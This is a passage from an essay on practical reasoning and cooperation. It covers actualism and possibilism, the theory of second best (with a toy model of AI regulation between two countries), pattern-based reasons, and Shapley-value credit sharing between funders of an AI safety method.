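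Kiesewetter (2018), in *Contrary-to-Duty Scenarios, Deontic Dilemmas, and Transmission Principles*, answers each point.

- *The tinfoil hat.* White's objection assumes that you ought to do whatever follows logically from something you ought to do, which is the rule behind the puzzle about posting or burning a letter. Actualists can't accept the rule anyway, because they deny that someone who ought to take the day off and see the doctor ought to take the day off.
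- *The source of the irrationality.* A belief can be a response to one failure of rationality and the cause of another. Someone who believes that they have two incompatible obligations will make a further mistake as long as they believe it.
- *The country doctor.* She knows that she won't help the first patient, so she can't be staying away from the second *in order to* help the first. The reason exists, but she isn't acting on it.

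Kiesewetter accepts that his account of how reasons pass between options needs a restriction. Suppose two equally good counters sell tickets for a concert you want to see. The reason to buy a ticket at one counter isn't a reason against buying it at the other. He therefore limits the account to reasons you can't ignore without losing something.

Kiesewetter's reply about irrationality is strong, because a person deciding what to do needs to settle on one plan. But the plan he recommends is good only if the person carries it out. Someone who has broken the same resolution ten times has evidence that they will break it again, and it would be strange to ignore that evidence when deciding whether to take the day off. Kiesewetter's conditional allows this evidence some weight, but on his view you still ought to take the day off, because you ought to see the doctor and can't if you go to work.

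The two philosophers mostly agree about failures outside the agent's control. White sets these cases aside because he doesn't think they threaten the principle about necessary means. Kiesewetter suggests that if you can't even form the intention to see the doctor, it is plausibly no longer true that you ought to see the doctor, so there is no "ought" that could carry over to taking the day off.

### When other people won't do their part

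A research team can finish a safety method, but it can't adopt the method on behalf of every AI company. When deciding whether to do the work, the team therefore has to consider how likely the companies are to adopt the method, which it may be able to influence. Possibilists can accept this too, because their view concerns what the agent could do, and the team can't make the companies' choices for them.

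Other people's failures can also create reasons. Shea's *Why Plan-Expressivists Can't Pick up the Moral Slack* considers inferences of the form "B should do it, but he won't, so A should". For example, if Bob has promised to visit his lonely great-aunt but isn't going to, his sister Ann may have a reason to go that she wouldn't otherwise have. Similarly, if companies won't test their own models properly, outside researchers have more reason to test them.

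Ann's visit helps because it replaces Bob's. But when the parts have to work together, doing your part perfectly can be useless or even harmful if somebody else does nothing.

### The theory of second best

In 1956, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that when the best possible outcome requires several conditions and one of them can't be met, the best outcome still available may require departing from the others as well. Meeting more of the original conditions therefore doesn't necessarily improve the outcome.

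A standard example is a monopoly whose factories pollute a river. The ideal outcome requires competition and a charge for pollution. A monopolist keeps output low to keep prices high, which also limits the pollution. If no government will charge for pollution, breaking up the monopoly raises output, and the harm from the extra pollution could outweigh the benefit to customers.

A small model shows what determines the result. Suppose two countries each choose how strictly to regulate AI, from 0 (no rules) to 1 (ideal rules). Let *x* and *y* be their choices, and let the total loss be

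(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *y*)² + *g*(*x* − *y*)²

The first two terms are the harm from weak rules in each country. The last is the harm from the gap between the two countries' rules, because risky work moves to the country with weaker ones, and *g* measures how serious that problem is. The loss is zero if both countries choose 1. Now suppose that the second country will have no rules (*y* = 0), regardless of what the first does. The first country then does best by choosing *x* = 1/(1 + *g*).

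| Harm from a gap (*g*) | Best choice of *x* | Loss at the best choice | Loss with ideal rules | Loss with no rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 4 | 2 |

If the gap does no harm, the first country should adopt ideal rules whatever the other country does. If the gap does a little harm, ideal rules are better than none, but somewhat weaker rules are better still. If the gap does a lot of harm, ideal rules are worse than none, though weak rules still help slightly.

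The theory of second best shows only that the value of one part of a plan depends on how it interacts with the other parts, so it can't be inferred from the ideal plan alone. The theory is therefore not a general argument for giving up when others won't cooperate. In the earlier example of obedient AI, the interaction was so strong that obedience did harm when there were no limits on the operator. In the standard example of a safety programme, there is no such interaction, and a method that developers ignore has no effect beyond the money spent on it.

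### Reasons to do your part anyway

Judging each act by its own consequences can leave people stuck with a bad joint result. The philosopher Donald Regan described two people who each have a button. If both push, the result is worth 10. If neither pushes, it is worth 6, and if only one pushes, it is worth 0. When neither pushes, the result is worth 4 less than if both had pushed. Yet each person has done the best they could given what the other did, since pushing alone would have lowered the value from 6 to 0.

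Woodard explains what has gone wrong by arguing that people can have *pattern-based* reasons, which are reasons to do something because it is part of a good pattern of action by several people. More controversially, he thinks a person can have such a reason even if the others aren't willing to do their parts. On this view, each person in Regan's example has a reason to push, whatever the other does.

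This doesn't mean that each of them should push. Woodard holds that other reasons can outweigh a pattern-based reason. Someone who is sure that the other person won't push has a strong reason not to push, because pushing alone would destroy 6 units of value. In his ticket example, Smith may likewise have some reason to buy the ticket as her part in a good plan, but the waste of money outweighs it.

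A critic can ask what difference the extra reason makes. If it is always outweighed when the others won't cooperate, it never changes what anyone should do in those cases. If it sometimes outweighs the other reasons, people should sometimes make the world worse for the sake of a plan that won't be carried out. Defenders can accept that conclusion when the loss is small. Many people think they should vote honestly or refuse a bribe even if everyone around them is corrupt.

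Those examples are weaker evidence than they look, because there are other explanations for them. Taking a bribe is unfair to somebody, and refusing one may encourage others to refuse. A company that adopts a costly safeguard alone may show that the safeguard is practical, which makes it easier for a government to require. The company then has an ordinary reason based on consequences, since its act raises the probability that others will follow.

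Another difficulty is that every act belongs to many possible patterns. For example, leaving your front door unlocked is your part in a pattern in which everyone does the same and nobody steals. That pattern would be good, but it is hard to believe that it gives anyone a reason to leave the door unlocked in a city with many burglars. A theory of pattern-based reasons therefore needs to specify which patterns give people reasons. If it includes only those that others are fairly likely to join, it no longer includes the controversial part of Woodard's view.

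The idea is most helpful when people don't yet know what the others will do. In Regan's example, a person who judges only by consequences should push if the chance that the other will push is above 0.375, the point where pushing and holding back have equal expected value (10 × 0.375 = 6 × 0.625). Two people who each put that chance at 0.3 will both hold back. If each also gives some weight to the better pattern, both may push, and both will have been too pessimistic about the other.

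### Two funders and one benefit

Suppose one funder can pay for research on a safety method and another can pay for a campaign to get developers to adopt it. The research and the campaign together bring a benefit worth 100, but either alone brings nothing. They cost the same, and both funders care about the total benefit rather than about who produces it. The table shows the benefit minus the two funders' total spending.

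| Cost of each part | Both pay | Only one pays | Neither pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | −20 | −60 | 0 |
| 30 | 40 | −30 | 0 |

If the cost to each funder is 60 and each expects the other to pay, each reasons that there would be no benefit without its own money, so its 60 buys a benefit worth 100. Both pay, and together they spend 120 on something worth 100.

Each funder is right about the difference its own payment makes. If one withdrew while the other still paid, the result would fall from −20 to −60. But each treats the other's 60 as already spent and counts the whole benefit of 100 as the return on its own money. The two returns add up to 200, twice the actual benefit.

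### Sharing the credit

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint benefit. If the parties join one at a time, each gets credit for what it adds when it joins. A party's *Shapley value* is its average credit over every possible order of joining.

Whether the research funder or the campaign funder joins first, the first to join adds nothing and the second adds 100. Each therefore has a Shapley value of (0 + 100)/2 = 50. A funder who compares 50 with a cost of 60 won't pay, so the pair avoids losing 20.

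Shapley values always add up to the total benefit, so nobody counts any of it twice. If *n* parties are all necessary, each gets 1/*n* of the total. A party that never adds anything gets nothing, and parties that contribute in the same way get the same amount. These rules divide credit sensibly, but a party's share of the credit isn't always a good guide to what it should do next.

If the campaign funder has already spent its 60 and can't get the money back, the research funder should pay, because its own 60 will now produce a benefit of 100. If it refused because its share of the credit is only 50, a net gain of 40 would be lost.

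Shapley values also don't account for unequal costs. If the research costs 60 and the campaign costs 20, the project is worth doing, because it brings 100 for a total of 80. But each funder's Shapley value is still 50, which is less than the research costs, so the research funder refuses. The funders could solve this by dividing the benefit that remains after costs. That is 20, so each would be credited with a net gain of 10. The same method credits each funder with 20 when each part costs 30, and with zero when each part costs 60, because the pair then does best by spending nothing.

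The result also depends on which parties are counted. Suppose both parts cost 30, but the project also needs signatures from two officials, who can sign at no cost. Each of the four necessary parties now has a Shapley value of 25. Neither funder would pay 30 for a share of 25, although the project still costs 60 and is worth 100. Subtracting the costs before dividing the benefit again avoids the mistake, since every party is then credited with 10.

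Even that correction doesn't help when somebody else would step in. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, four people standing on a platform can save 100 trapped miners. You could join three others on the platform, or go elsewhere and save ten people by yourself, in which case a fifth person will take your place. Each of the five possible rescuers has a Shapley value of 20 lives, so joining seems better than saving ten. But 110 people live if you go elsewhere, compared with 100 if you join. The right choice depends on the difference you make, given what the others will do.

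### When each waits for the other

Now suppose each part costs 30. If both funders pay, they gain 40 together, and each funder's Shapley value of 50 is well above its cost. But a funder can't infer from its Shapley value whether the other will pay, and if the other refuses, the 30 is wasted.

Let *q* be the probability that the other funder pays. Paying then has an expected net benefit of

100 × *q* − 30

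This is positive only if *q* is above 0.3, which is also the break-even probability for a possible gain of 70 and loss of 30. (The other funder's cost is left out because, if the two choose separately, this funder's choice doesn't affect it.) If each thinks the other is only 20% likely to pay, neither pays, and they miss a net gain of 40. Each also sees the other refuse, so nothing corrects their pessimism.

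This is harder when more parties are necessary. Suppose ten funders must each pay 9 for the same benefit of 100. Together they would spend 90, for a net gain of 10. Each should pay if the chance that all nine others pay is above 0.09. If the others decide independently and are equally likely to pay, each must be at least about 77% likely to pay. A project can therefore fail even when every funder thinks that each of the others will probably pay.

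The two funders can avoid this problem if each makes a reliable pledge to pay 30 on condition that the other pays too. Neither can then waste its money by paying alone, so the pledge is worth making even if *q* is low. Alternatively, one funder could pay first and in public. The other would then know that paying 30 would produce a benefit of 100, which gives it a strong reason to pay. The first funder still needs some confidence that the second can see the payment, has the money and agrees about the benefit.

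Pledges don't make the project worthwhile when each part costs 60. If one funder promises 60 on condition that the other pays 60, and both pay, the total loss is 20. The loss is the same if one funder pays first and the other follows as expected. The first funder should count the other funder's 60 as a cost of its decision, because that money could have done good elsewhere.
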